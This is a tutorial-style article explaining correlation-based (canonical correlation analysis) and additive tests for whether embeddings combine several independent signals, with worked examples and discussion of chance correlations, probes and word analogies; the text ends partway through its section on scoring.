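# Testing whether an embedding combines several independent signals: correlation and additive tests

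## What does it mean for an embedding to combine several signals?

An embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that a machine-learning model assigns to an item such as a word, a sentence or the user of a website. Software can add, compare and sort vectors more easily than the items themselves. Nobody decides beforehand what each number will stand for, and a single embedding may reflect several properties at once, such as a word's root and suffix or a film viewer's age and gender. A signal is any property of the items that affects their embeddings. Two statistical tests check for several signals in one set of embeddings. The correlation test measures how closely known properties of the items correlate with the embeddings, and the additive test checks whether each embedding can be rebuilt as a sum of one vector per property.

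Most embeddings are by-products of training on a prediction task. Word2vec, a 2013 program for word embeddings, learns to predict a word from its neighbours in a text, or the neighbours from the word. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them gradually to improve the predictions. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, as "doctor" and "nurse" do because both appear near "hospital" and "patient". Recommendation systems get their embeddings in much the same way. In *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) used MovieLens, a public collection of a million ratings that 6,040 viewers gave to about 3,900 films. They gave every viewer and film a random vector, then adjusted the vectors so that true ratings scored higher than made-up ones.

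A procedure like this keeps information that helps the prediction, including facts that nobody entered. People of different ages like different films, so an embedding computed from ratings alone can reveal a viewer's age. It is unlikely to reveal a property unrelated to what people watch, such as blood group.

### Two tables and a small example

Both tests need two matrices whose rows represent the same items in the same order. The attribute matrix A has one column per attribute. An attribute is a labelled property being tested as a possible signal, and an entry is 1 if the item has the property and 0 if it does not. Each row of the embedding matrix U is an item's embedding. With N items, n attributes and m embedding dimensions, A is N × n and U is N × m. In a word experiment from *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025), A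 had 278 rows for words and 45 columns for roots and suffixes, while U had 300 columns. The word "weightily" gets a 1 under "y" and "ly" and a 0 under "ness".

An example small enough to check by hand has four items, two signals and two dimensions. Each item has a colour c, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a shape s, which is +1 for round and −1 for square. Its embedding is

c(2, 1) + s(1, −1).

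Here are A (the four columns of zeros and ones) and U (the last two columns) side by side:

| Item | red | blue | round | square | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, round | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| red, square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue, round | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| blue, square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

Each of the m numbers in an embedding is a coordinate. Here the first coordinate is x₁ = 2c + s and the second is x₂ = c − s, so both depend on colour and shape. A coordinate or embedding that carries more than one signal is called fused. We can still recover both signals exactly by combining the coordinates. Adding them cancels shape: x₁ + x₂ = 3c. Subtracting twice the second from the first cancels colour: x₁ − 2x₂ = 3s. For the point (−1, −2), these give −3 and 3, so c = −1 and s = 1, which means the item is blue and round. A weighted sum of coordinates like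 these is called a direction, so this example has one direction for colour and another for shape.

There are three separate questions here: whether a single coordinate is fused, whether the embedding as a whole carries several signals, and whether it stores those signals separably. Signals are stored separably when each one contributes a part of its own that stays the same whatever the others are. In the example, the answer to all three questions is yes, but the answers differ for other embeddings of the same four items. If the embedding were (c, s), neither coordinate would be fused, but the embedding would still carry both signals separably. If it were (c, cs), the four points would be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). These are all different, so the embedding would still carry both colour and shape. But changing round to square would move a red item down by two and a blue item up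 by two, so shape would have no vector of its own.

Some researchers define separable storage more strictly. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, require a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. They prove that under standard training, classifiers that have seen only some combinations of concepts can handle all the rest correctly and stably only if the embedding has this geometry. They found it only partially in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. The colour-and-shape example would fail the right-angle requirement, since (2, 1) and (1, −1) meet at about 72 degrees. As a result, reading along colour's own vector gives 2x₁ + x₂ = 5c + s, which still includes some shape. Reading colour alone requires the direction (1, 1) instead. The two tests require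 only a sum, with or without right angles.

### When a single axis means something

Rotating the axes can change whether a single coordinate carries only one signal, but it doesn't change how much information the embedding carries or whether it is a sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. If we rotate the axes of the example by 45 degrees, the new first coordinate is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which is about 2.12c and depends only on colour. The new second coordinate is (x₂ − x₁)/√2 = −(c + 2s)/√2, which still depends on both colour and shape. The distances between the four points stay the same, so the embedding carries as much information as before. It is also still a sum of a colour vector, now (2.12, −0.71), and a shape vector, now (0, −1.41). No rotation can make one coordinate depend only on colour and the other only on shape, because the directions that read out colour and shape, (1, 1) and (1,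 −2) in the original coordinates, are not perpendicular, as the axes must be.

For many embeddings, the choice of axes is arbitrary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) show this for word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If you multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that come next by the inverse of M, the coordinates change but the model's output stays the same. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) makes the same point about rotating one layer of a network and undoing the rotation in the next. Where this freedom exists, a single coordinate, such as the seventh, has no fixed meaning.

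Individual axes can mean something only when the model or its training singles them out. Elhage and colleagues named such axes a privileged basis. The usual cause is an operation that treats each coordinate separately. For example, many networks set negative numbers to zero between layers. This leaves the point (3, 0) unchanged, but after the 45-degree turn the same point is (2.12, −2.12), and its second coordinate becomes zero. The film embeddings in *Compositional Fusion* are a less obvious case. Their scoring rule, DistMult, multiplies the viewer's, the rating's and the film's numbers coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Rotating viewers and films together generally changes the total, so the choice of axes matters, though nothing in the rule makes any of them represent age.

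Training can also be designed to produce meaningful axes. In Matryoshka learning, a model has to do its task with only the first few coordinates of the embedding, then with more of them, up to the full length. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) shows that training on every possible length removes all freedom to rotate the embedding and leaves only the sign of each coordinate undetermined. Training on a few lengths, such as two, four and eight, still permits rotations within each block of coordinates. The resulting coordinates are ordered by usefulness for the task, but a useful coordinate may well combine several signals.

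In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the axes matter in today's language models. They took the internal vectors of 12 models, found the single coordinate that correlated best with each linguistic feature, and checked that correlation on fresh material. Then they rotated the vectors at random and repeated the procedure. Correlations were higher on the original axes than on the random ones for all five kinds of feature, from word endings to emotional tone, with average gaps between 0.018 and 0.054. The best rotation they could find gave much higher correlations than the original axes. The advantage of the original axes (measured here by matching coordinates between separately trained models) was close to zero before training and grew during it. Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update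 of each weight separately, may be one cause. The gaps are consistent but small, and a coordinate that is privileged in this sense can still respond to several things at once. Examining an embedding one coordinate at a time is therefore a poor way to find out which signals it carries, and neither of the two tests works that way.

### Independence in the data and independence in the encoding

Signals can be independent in the data or in how an embedding encodes them. They are independent in the data when knowing one does not help predict the other across the items in the collection. An embedding encodes them independently when each signal's contribution does not depend on the other, which is the separable storage described in the example.

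Neither kind of independence implies the other. Suppose a collection of 100 items has 45 red round ones, 45 blue square ones and five of each remaining kind. Colour and shape now have a correlation of 0.8, and guessing an item's shape from its colour would be right 90% of the time. The embedding is still c(2, 1) + s(1, −1), so x₁ + x₂ is still exactly 3c. Conversely, if the collection has 25 items of each kind, colour and shape are independent in the data, but the encoding (c, cs) is still as far from separable as before. Uselis and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two kinds of independence and make no assumption about how often each combination of concepts occurs.

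Attributes are rarely independent in real data. For example, film viewers who are students tend to be young, so some of what looks like a signal for occupation may be a signal for age.

### Information that is present and information that a linear function can reach

A simple method may fail to recover a signal even when the embedding contains it. Suppose we drop x₂ from the example. The remaining coordinate, x₁, takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, which are all different, so it still determines each item's colour and shape. Colour is easy to recover because it is the sign of x₁. Shape is harder because the items alternate square, round, square, round from −3 to 3, and no single cut-off puts more than three of the four on the correct side. Shape is harder still to recover from the embedding (c, cs). Multiplying the two coordinates gives the shape exactly, but every weighted sum of them has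 zero correlation with shape.

The standard way to find which attributes can be easily read from an embedding is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts an attribute from the embedding. In *EXTRACT*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) used one alongside the correlation and additive tests to look for private attributes of film viewers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition that fits this practice. An embedding linearly represents a feature if some linear function of the embedding, plus a constant, predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether an embedding meets this definition depends on the model, the layer, the feature and the data, so a claim that it does should specify all four.

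A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which feature it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues probed a network that had learnt Othello from records of play. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player or the opponent reached 99 per cent. A stone's owner and the side to move together determine its colour, just as the two coordinates of (c, cs) together determine the shape, so the weak colour probes did not mean that the network lacked the colour information.

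Information theory has a formal version of this distinction. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from encrypted messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans that a reader with limited computing power cannot use. It then measures information relative to a permitted class of readers, such as linear functions. An embedding can also hold information about a pair of signals but none about either signal alone. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) gives a simple case, in which storing only whether two fair coin tosses differ keeps one bit about the pair and zero about each toss. In our example, such an embedding would keep only cs.

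Guo and colleagues note in *Compositional Fusion* that proving information is absent may be impossible, while proving that a linear function cannot extract it can be simple. They add that the second proof may be enough in practical applications. That holds if whatever uses the embedding next is linear. The proof gives little assurance if the embedding goes into a multilayer network, which could compute a product such as x₁x₂.

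A successful linear probe also does not show that an embedding is a linear function of the attributes the probe recovers. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) simulated two underlying quantities and fed them through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 output dimensions, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. If features are varied enough, nearly anything can be recovered from them linearly. The paper then tested the reverse direction, predicting the network's output linearly from the two quantities. This explained only about 20 per cent of the variance for the random network, but over 99 per cent for a network of the same kind trained with a penalty on large weights. The additive test works in this reverse direction, predicting an embedding from attributes.

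### Where the two tests come from

Xu, Guo and Cristianini (2023), in *On Compositionality in Data Embedding*, proposed two tests of whether an embedding decomposes into parts that can be understood separately. They tried the tests on sentences and on knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as "this viewer gave that film four stars". Later that year, *EXTRACT* used the tests to detect private information and called them detect-CCA and detect-LD. *Compositional Fusion* also applied them to word embeddings and renamed the tests Correlation-based Fusion Detection and Additive Fusion Detection. The correlation test uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of attributes and of embedding coordinates that correlate most strongly. The additive test solves the equation AX = U for a matrix X with one vector per attribute, then predicts embeddings that were not used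 to find X. In 2025, Guo and colleagues combined the two tests into a single procedure and applied it to newer sentence models, to separate layers within a model and to successive stages of training. They state that it detects only linear, additive structure, and only for attributes that someone has listed.

Both tests compare their result with a shuffled baseline, the score obtained after randomly re-pairing the items' attributes with other items' embeddings. Guo and colleagues usually shuffle 100 times and count a result as significant at the 1 per cent level if the true pairing scores better than every shuffled one.

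## How does the correlation test work?

The plainest version of the test correlates every coordinate of the embedding with every attribute. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and it is 0 when a straight-line fit to one quantity gives no help in predicting the other. In the colour-and-shape example the correlations are:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| colour | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| shape | 0.447 | −0.707 |

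Colour and shape are uncorrelated across the four items, so the squared correlations in each column add up to the share of that coordinate's variance that the two attributes explain together. For x₁, the squares are 0.8 and 0.2, so colour explains 80 per cent of the variance and shape explains the other 20 per cent. For x₂, each attribute explains half.

The table shows that both coordinates are fused, but it is less informative about the embedding as a whole. Neither coordinate has a correlation with shape larger than 0.707 in size, yet x₁ − 2x₂ is exactly 3s. The table also depends on the axes, because after the 45-degree rotation the first coordinate has a correlation of 1 with colour and 0 with shape. Large tables also contain many correlations that look significant by chance. The sentence experiment of Guo and colleagues used 47 concepts and embeddings of 384 coordinates, which would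 give 18,048 correlations. About 180 of them would look significant at the 1 per cent level even if the embeddings had nothing to do with the concepts.

### Canonical correlation analysis, step by step

Canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, correlates weighted sums of columns instead of single columns. Each attribute and each coordinate gets a weight, so every item has two weighted sums, one of its attributes and one of its coordinates. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between the two sums that any choice of weights can reach. The sums that reach it are the first pair of canonical variables, or the first component. The second component is the pair with the highest correlation among sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and later components follow the same rule. There can't be more components than independent columns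 in the narrower table, so 47 concepts and 384 coordinates give at most 47 components.

Matrix algebra finds all the weights at once, without a search. The first step is to centre each column by subtracting its mean. In the example, the "red" column (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (½, ½, −½, −½), and the "blue" column becomes the negative of that, so one of the two is redundant. Redundant columns would prevent a matrix inversion needed later, so we keep one column per attribute. Up to scale, the remaining columns are c and s. The coordinates x₁ and x₂ already have a mean of 0.

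The next step is to compute covariances. The covariance of two centred columns is the average of their products, and the covariance of a column with itself is its variance. For the example they are:

| | c | s | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **c** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **s** | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **x₁** | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **x₂** | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

This table contains three matrices. The top left block, V, holds the covariances among the attributes. The bottom right block, W, holds the covariances among the coordinates. The top right block, C, holds the covariances between attributes and coordinates.

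Whitening then removes the internal structure of each table. It recombines the columns so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, which amounts to multiplying the centred attributes by V^(−1/2) and the centred embeddings by W^(−1/2). The attributes in the example are already white. The new embedding coordinates are (5x₁ − x₂)/(3√13) and (8x₂ − x₁)/(3√13), which move the four points to these positions:

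- red, round: (1.39, −0.28)
- red, square: (0.28, 1.39)
- blue, round: (−0.28, −1.39)
- blue, square: (−1.39, 0.28)

The original points formed a slanted parallelogram. The whitened ones form a square, and so do the four points (c, s).

The last step is to turn one whitened table until it matches the other as closely as possible. The covariances between the whitened tables form the matrix K = V^(−1/2) C W^(−1/2). A singular value decomposition splits K into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are the canonical correlations. In the example, K has the rows (0.83, 0.55) and (0.55, −0.83). These rows have length 1 and meet at a right angle, so K turns and flips the plane without stretching it. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, and one square can be turned and flipped to fit exactly on top of the other.

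Undoing the whitening turns the two rotations into canonical weights for the original columns. In the example, one valid answer pairs c with (x₁ + x₂)/3 and s with (x₁ − 2x₂)/3. These are the same two directions that recovered colour and shape earlier.

### Reading weights and loadings

Other answers can be equally valid. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, show that when two canonical correlations are equal, the data determine only the space that the two components span, and any rotation within that space fits just as well. A program could therefore return c + s and c − s instead of colour and shape. The sum c + s is 2 for the red round item, −2 for the blue square one and 0 for the other two, so it blends both attributes even though the embedding stores them separably. Exact ties are unusual in real data, but near-ties cause a similar problem because a small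 change in the sample can rotate the components substantially.

Blending can also happen when no canonical correlations are tied. If we drop x₂ and keep only x₁ = 2c + s, there is one canonical correlation, equal to 1, and the attribute side of its component is 2c + s. The method looks for the mixture of attributes that the embedding predicts best, whether or not that mixture corresponds to a named attribute. Correlated attributes are a further obstacle because components must be uncorrelated with one another, so they can't match age and occupation one to one when those two are correlated in the data.

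A component can be described by its weights or its loadings. The weights are the multipliers in the weighted sum. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) defines the loadings as the correlations between the finished sum and each original column. The two can differ sharply. For example, the component c + s equals (2x₁ − x₂)/3 on the embedding side, so x₂ has a weight of −1/3, which cancels an unwanted part of x₁. But the loading of x₂ is 0, because x₂ = c − s is uncorrelated with c + s. The weights are needed to rebuild the component, and the loadings show which coordinates vary with it.

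When 0-or-1 attributes record whether each item is red or blue, only the difference between the weights of "red" and "blue" is meaningful. Adding the same number to both weights adds a constant to every item's sum, and centring removes it, so weights of 1 and −1 describe the same component as weights of 2 and 0. In *Compositional Fusion*, Guo and colleagues plot the weight of each demographic attribute on the second component for film viewers and treat the weights as each attribute's contribution to the fusion. The plot shows which attributes the component sets against each other, but a single bar doesn't measure how much of the embedding is due to that attribute.

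### What the correlations leave open

Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M leaves all the canonical correlations unchanged. If the weights b gave the sum Ub before, the weights M⁻¹b give the same sum afterwards, because UM · M⁻¹b = Ub. The set of possible weighted sums is therefore the same, and so is the best correlation. Recoding the attributes by an invertible matrix also leaves the correlations unchanged.

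*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) counts this as an advantage for comparing layers of neural networks, since a network typically applies a linear map to a layer's output before using it. The paper also uses the method to compare different networks, whose individual coordinates have no natural pairing. The same property is a limitation for detecting fusion. The embedding (c, s) has no fused coordinates and keeps its signals at right angles. An invertible matrix turns it into the colour-and-shape example (2c + s, c − s), where both coordinates are fused and the signals are not at right angles. Both embeddings have canonical correlations of 1 and 1, so the test can't distinguish them.

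In clean data, the size of a signal doesn't affect its score either. The embedding (c, s/1000) also scores 1 for colour and 1 for shape, although shape accounts for only about a millionth of the total variance. Any noise of ordinary size would hide the shape signal. By contrast, (c, cs) scores 1 for colour and 0 for shape, because linear functions can't recover shape from it.

### Comparison with a linear probe for each attribute

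A linear probe that uses regression is the correlation test with a single attribute. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* that multiple regression is canonical correlation analysis with one variable on one side. They add that discriminant analysis, a standard way to build a linear classifier, is the same analysis with binary variables on one side. The probe and the correlation test differ once there are several attributes.

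The first canonical correlation is at least as high as the correlation any single probe achieves on the same data, because the test also optimizes the mixture of attributes. With x₁ alone as the embedding, a probe for colour reaches 0.894 and a probe for shape 0.447, while the canonical correlation is 1 because the blend 2c + s can be read perfectly from x₁. A canonical correlation of 1 therefore doesn't show that either attribute can be read perfectly on its own.

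Probes have the opposite weakness and can count one signal twice. Suppose the embedding of the 100 items, in which colour and shape have a correlation of 0.8, consists of colour (c) alone. The probe for colour reaches 1 and the probe for shape reaches 0.8, though the embedding has no separate shape signal. The correlation test finds one component, made of colour only. Probes are better for checking whether a named attribute is readable, and the correlation test is better for counting how many distinct mixtures are readable. Because one signal can produce a high canonical correlation by itself, showing that an embedding combines several signals requires at least two components above chance or a closer look at what the first one contains.

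### How high a correlation can chance produce?

Canonical correlation analysis picks the best of infinitely many weightings, so it finds some correlation even in unrelated data. Suppose each of the four items receives three random numbers as its embedding. Matching an attribute for all four items means solving four equations, and the three weights and a constant provide four unknowns. An exact solution therefore almost always exists, even for an attribute assigned by coin toss.

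Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023) explain in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* that, at any scale, when there are at least as many dimensions as items, every canonical correlation is 1 and carries no information about the world. Even with fewer dimensions than items, if n + m is greater than N, at least n + m − N of the correlations must be 1, because the two sets of columns can't fit in N dimensions without overlapping.

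Below that point, chance correlations fall short of 1 but can still be large. For unrelated Gaussian (normally distributed) data in large tables, the highest canonical correlation is close to

√(p(1 − q)) + √(q(1 − p)), where p = n/N and q = m/N.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the square of this expression and credit it to Wachter (1980) and Johnstone (2008). The expression equals 1 when n + m = N, as it should. The attribute matrix can consist of zeros and ones because only one of the two tables needs to be Gaussian. Real embeddings are only approximately Gaussian, which is one reason to shuffle the data as well as use the formula.

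Guo and colleagues ran experiments of different sizes, so the chance levels are very different. They took sentence embeddings from three models: SBERT, a version of the language model BERT trained to compare sentences; OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose embeddings have 1,536 dimensions by default; and Meta's language model Llama 2.

| Items and embedding | N | n | m | N/(n + m) | Highest correlation expected by chance |
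|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film viewers | 6,040 | 9 | 50 | 102 | 0.13 |
| Words with suffixes, word2vec | 15,342 | 81 | 300 | 40 | 0.21 |
| Sentences, SBERT | 2,458 | 47 | 384 | 5.7 | 0.52 |
| Sentences, OpenAI | 2,458 | 47 | 1,536 | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| Sentences, Llama | 2,458 | 47 | 4,096 | 0.6 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.5 would be strong evidence for the film viewers but no evidence for the SBERT sentences. In this form, the test can't distinguish the true pairing from the shuffled ones for Llama, because they would all have a correlation of 1. Guo and colleagues left Llama out of the correlation test because of its high dimensionality.

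Chance can also hide a real signal. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017) shows that when a few true correlations sit among many unrelated dimensions, a true correlation stands out from the noise only above a threshold. For the SBERT table, that threshold is about 0.25. Anything weaker leaves the highest observed correlation at about 0.52, the same as if there were no true correlation. A true correlation of 0.3 would raise it only to about 0.53. A true correlation of 0.5 would raise it to about 0.62, which stands out from the noise but overstates the true correlation.

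The estimated weights become less accurate, as the correlations do. Under Bykhovskaya and Gorin's formulas, the embedding side of the estimated component in that last case would have a correlation of only about 0.81 with the true one. Adding more items helps only if the number of dimensions doesn't grow proportionally.

### How many items are enough?

Helmer and colleagues studied this question by simulation, with brain research in mind. They generated pairs of data sets with one built-in association of known strength, drew samples of different sizes, and compared the estimates with the true values. They measured sample size as the number of samples per feature, counting the features of both data sets, which is N/(n + m) in the notation used here.

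With few samples, the estimated correlations were too high and the weights were close to arbitrary. Two independent datasets drawn from the same population gave weights with an average similarity near 0. For a true correlation of 0.3, about 50 samples per feature were needed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the association and errors below 10 per cent in its strength, weights, scores and loadings. Typical studies in the field had about 5. Stronger associations need fewer samples. The SBERT sentences provide 5.7 samples per feature, so their weights deserve little trust unless the true correlation is high.

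The same group then collected 100 published canonical correlation analyses from 31 papers that linked brain measurements to behaviour. The number of samples per feature alone accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the reported correlations (R² = 0.83). Because the papers covered many kinds of data, much of the correlation they reported probably reflected this ratio. Selective reporting may have raised the correlations further. In two large collections of brain scans, each reduced to 100 features per table, about 1,000 people were too few for stable weights, but 20,000 were enough.

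Canonical correlation analysis can produce high correlations that nearly disappear in new data, as an example from psychiatry shows. Drysdale and colleagues (2017) applied it to brain scans and symptoms to divide depression into four biological subtypes. Dinga and colleagues repeated the procedure on 187 people with depression or anxiety. They started with 37,675 measures of how strongly pairs of brain regions vary together and, as the original method required, kept the 150 that correlated best with any of 17 symptoms. The first two canonical correlations between these measures and the symptoms were 0.99 and 0.97. When the team fitted the weights on nine tenths of the people and applied them to the remaining tenth, the average correlations were 0.07 and −0.07.

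Putting 187, 17 and 150 into the chance formula gives 0.99, so unrelated data would produce the first result even without the selection step. That step added to the problem by picking the measures that happened to match the symptoms in this sample. A standard significance formula that ignored the selection gave p < 0.0001, but shuffled data put through the whole procedure often produced correlations just as high. Leaving out a single person also changed the loadings greatly. These results show that a canonical correlation of 0.99 can occur without a real relationship. They don't disprove the original finding, because the patients differed and Drysdale and colleagues had some indirect support from a further 92 patients.

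### Guarding against chance correlations

The most direct remedy, which also exposed the problem in the depression data, is to fit the weights on some items, freeze them, and compute the correlation on the others. For unrelated data, this held-out correlation averages 0 however many dimensions there are. Every step that uses the attributes, including any selection of columns, must use only the training items. Held-out correlations tend to be too low because the weights come from a limited sample. Helmer and colleagues found that held-out correlations underestimated the true value by about as much as the ordinary estimates overestimated it, so the true value probably lies between the two.

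Regularisation makes the fit less flexible. The ridge version adds a small number κ to each variance on the diagonal of W before whitening, so directions with little variance count less. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that, suitably scaled, this "canonical ridge" lies on a continuum between ordinary canonical correlation analysis and measures that give more weight to directions with more variance. It therefore loses the invariance described above. For the embedding (c, s/1000) and κ = 0.01, the penalised correlation is 0.995 for colour and 0.01 for shape. This helps if small directions are mostly noise, but the result then depends on how much variance a signal has in the embedding, not only on whether the signal is present.

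Sparse methods instead force most weights to zero. *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (2025) offers a fast version for data with many dimensions. Such methods work well when only a few columns matter. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that this assumption needs checking, and in their own share-price data the weights were spread over most columns. The assumption is doubtful for the coordinates of an embedding, whose axes are often arbitrary, but it may be more reasonable for a long list of attributes.

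A third approach is to shrink the embedding before running the test. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and the analyst keeps only the first few dozen or hundred. *SVCCA* (2017) does this before comparing layers of neural networks. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) explains that most of the variation in a learned representation tends to lie in a few dimensions, and that the many noisy dimensions remaining can create spuriously high correlations. Reducing the Llama embeddings from 4,096 dimensions to 100 would lower the chance level from 1 to about 0.34. Since the reduction doesn't use the attributes, it doesn't repeat the selection error of the depression study.

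Removing a direction with little variance may also remove a signal. For example, reducing (c, s/1000) to one dimension would remove shape altogether. Helmer and colleagues advise against routinely keeping any fixed number of components. In their largest data set, the correlation rose as they kept more brain components, up to about 20 to 40, and then levelled off. For behavioural components, it rose strongly only up to about 10.

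## How does the additive test work?

The additive test predicts the embedding of an item left out of the fit by adding up one vector for each of its attributes.

### Word analogies

The test grew out of the well-known word-embedding arithmetic king − man + woman ≈ queen. Subtracting "man" from "king" should leave something like royalty, and adding "woman" should turn that into "queen". *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) traces the method to a 2013 paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig. The method takes two pairs of words with the same relation, (a, a*) and (b, b*), and checks whether b + (a* − a) is close to b*. The difference a* − a is the first pair's offset. If both pairs have the same offset, the four words form a parallelogram.

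The colour-and-shape example follows this rule exactly. Red square minus blue square plus blue round is (1, 2) − (−3, 0) + (−1, −2) = (3, 0), which is the embedding of the red round item. Real word vectors are less regular, so the sum rarely equals the vector of a word. Programs therefore return the word with the highest cosine similarity to the sum. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

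Most programs also exclude the three input words from the possible answers, and the method's success depends heavily on this. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) reports that when every word was allowed as an answer, the nearest was b ("king" in the famous example) in 93 per cent of cases and a* in another 5 per cent. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) reports that allowing the input words cut accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 0.74 to 0.21, with answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". The exclusion has also distorted claims about bias. The query "he is to doctor as she is to …" returned "nurse" under the usual rule, but "doctor" when the input words were allowed. Nissim and colleagues accept that word embeddings contain human biases, but they consider analogies a poor way to measure them.

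Even with the input words excluded, the offset may contribute little to a right answer. If a and a* are close together, the sum stays near b, and the nearest remaining word may be b* anyway. Linzen tested this by ignoring the offset and choosing the nearest neighbour of b. For plurals, such as "banana" and "bananas", this was right 70 per cent of the time. Moving in the opposite direction from the offset was right 45 per cent of the time. The offset did help overall. The full method averaged 60 per cent across all kinds of analogy, 36 percentage points more than choosing the nearest neighbour. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, reports that the method gets worse as the related words become less similar.

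Offsets can also be similar for a reason unrelated to how the words are paired. Suppose all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another. The offsets from France to Paris and from China to Beijing will then be roughly parallel, but so will those from France to Beijing and from China to Paris. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets of true pairs with those of shuffled pairs. Their score is the chance that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means no difference. For word2vec, the score was 0.85 for inflections such as plurals, 0.68 for derived words, 0.56 for facts such as capitals and 0.54 for relations such as synonymy. They concluded that the standard analogy test should be abandoned, but that word embeddings contain some of the regularities it was meant to detect.

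The additive test avoids several of these problems. It estimates each vector from many items instead of one pair, and it counts every embedding as a possible answer, including those used in the fit. It has a shuffled baseline, like the score of Fournier and colleagues.

### Solving AX = U

The test looks for a matrix X with one row for each attribute value. Each row is an attribute vector with as many numbers as an embedding, so X is n × m. Multiplying A by X adds up the attribute vectors that belong to each item. In the colour-and-shape example, AX = U stands for four equations:

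- x_red + x_round = (3, 0)
- x_red + x_square = (1, 2)
- x_blue + x_round = (−1, −2)
- x_blue + x_square = (−3, 0)

These have an exact solution because the embedding really is a sum. Real embeddings almost never do, so the test uses least squares, which chooses X to make the total squared difference between AX and U as small as possible. The best X satisfies AᵀAX = AᵀU, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. If AᵀA has an inverse, the solution is

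X = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀU.

This amounts to a separate regression for each coordinate, with the attributes as predictors. Rotating the embeddings rotates the attribute vectors and leaves the errors unchanged, so the choice of axes doesn't matter here either.

### Leaving one item out

A good fit alone is weak evidence. If every word in a collection had its own root, the root vectors could reproduce all the embeddings perfectly, but they would be useless for predicting a new word. The test therefore predicts embeddings that played no part in the fit. Guo and colleagues describe the procedure, which is repeated for each item:

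1. Remove the item's row from A and from U.
2. Solve AX = U for the remaining items.
3. Add up the attribute vectors of the removed item to predict its embedding.
4. Compare the prediction with the true embedding.

In the example, removing the red round item leaves the last three equations. Adding the second and third, then subtracting the fourth, gives x_red + x_round = (1, 2) + (−1, −2) − (−3, 0) = (3, 0). This is the parallelogram rule again, and the prediction matches the removed item's embedding exactly. With more items, least squares combines many overlapping parallelograms.

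The fit can estimate an attribute value's vector only if at least one of the remaining items has that value, so Guo and colleagues left out roots with fewer than three words in their 2023 word experiment. The test also needs the removed item's combination of attributes to be absent from the remaining items, or it isn't predicting a new combination. Removing one young woman from the film data, for example, would leave many others in the fit. Guo and colleagues therefore averaged the embeddings of viewers with the same gender and age group, which reduced 6,040 viewers to 14 rows. They did the same with the 2,458 sentences in their 2025 study, which had 90 combinations of concepts. As a result, the scores describe group averages, which remove most individual differences.

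### Three scores

The test compares each prediction with the true embedding in three ways and averages each score over all items.

The squared error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. It is 0 for a perfect prediction, but its size depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding multiplies the error by four, so squared errors from different models are not directly comparable.

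Cosine similarity ignores length, so a prediction of (3, 0) for a true embedding of (6, 0) scores a perfect 1, although its squared error is 9. Cosine similarity can also be high because all the embeddings share a large offset. If we add (100, 100) to every embedding in the example, the red round and blue square items, which used to point in opposite directions, have a cosine similarity above 0.999. Almost any prediction would then score well, so a cosine similarity means little without a baseline from shuffled pairings. Guo and colleagues saw this in a BERT model before any training, where the true pairing scored 0.9884 and the shuffled ones averaged 0.9882.

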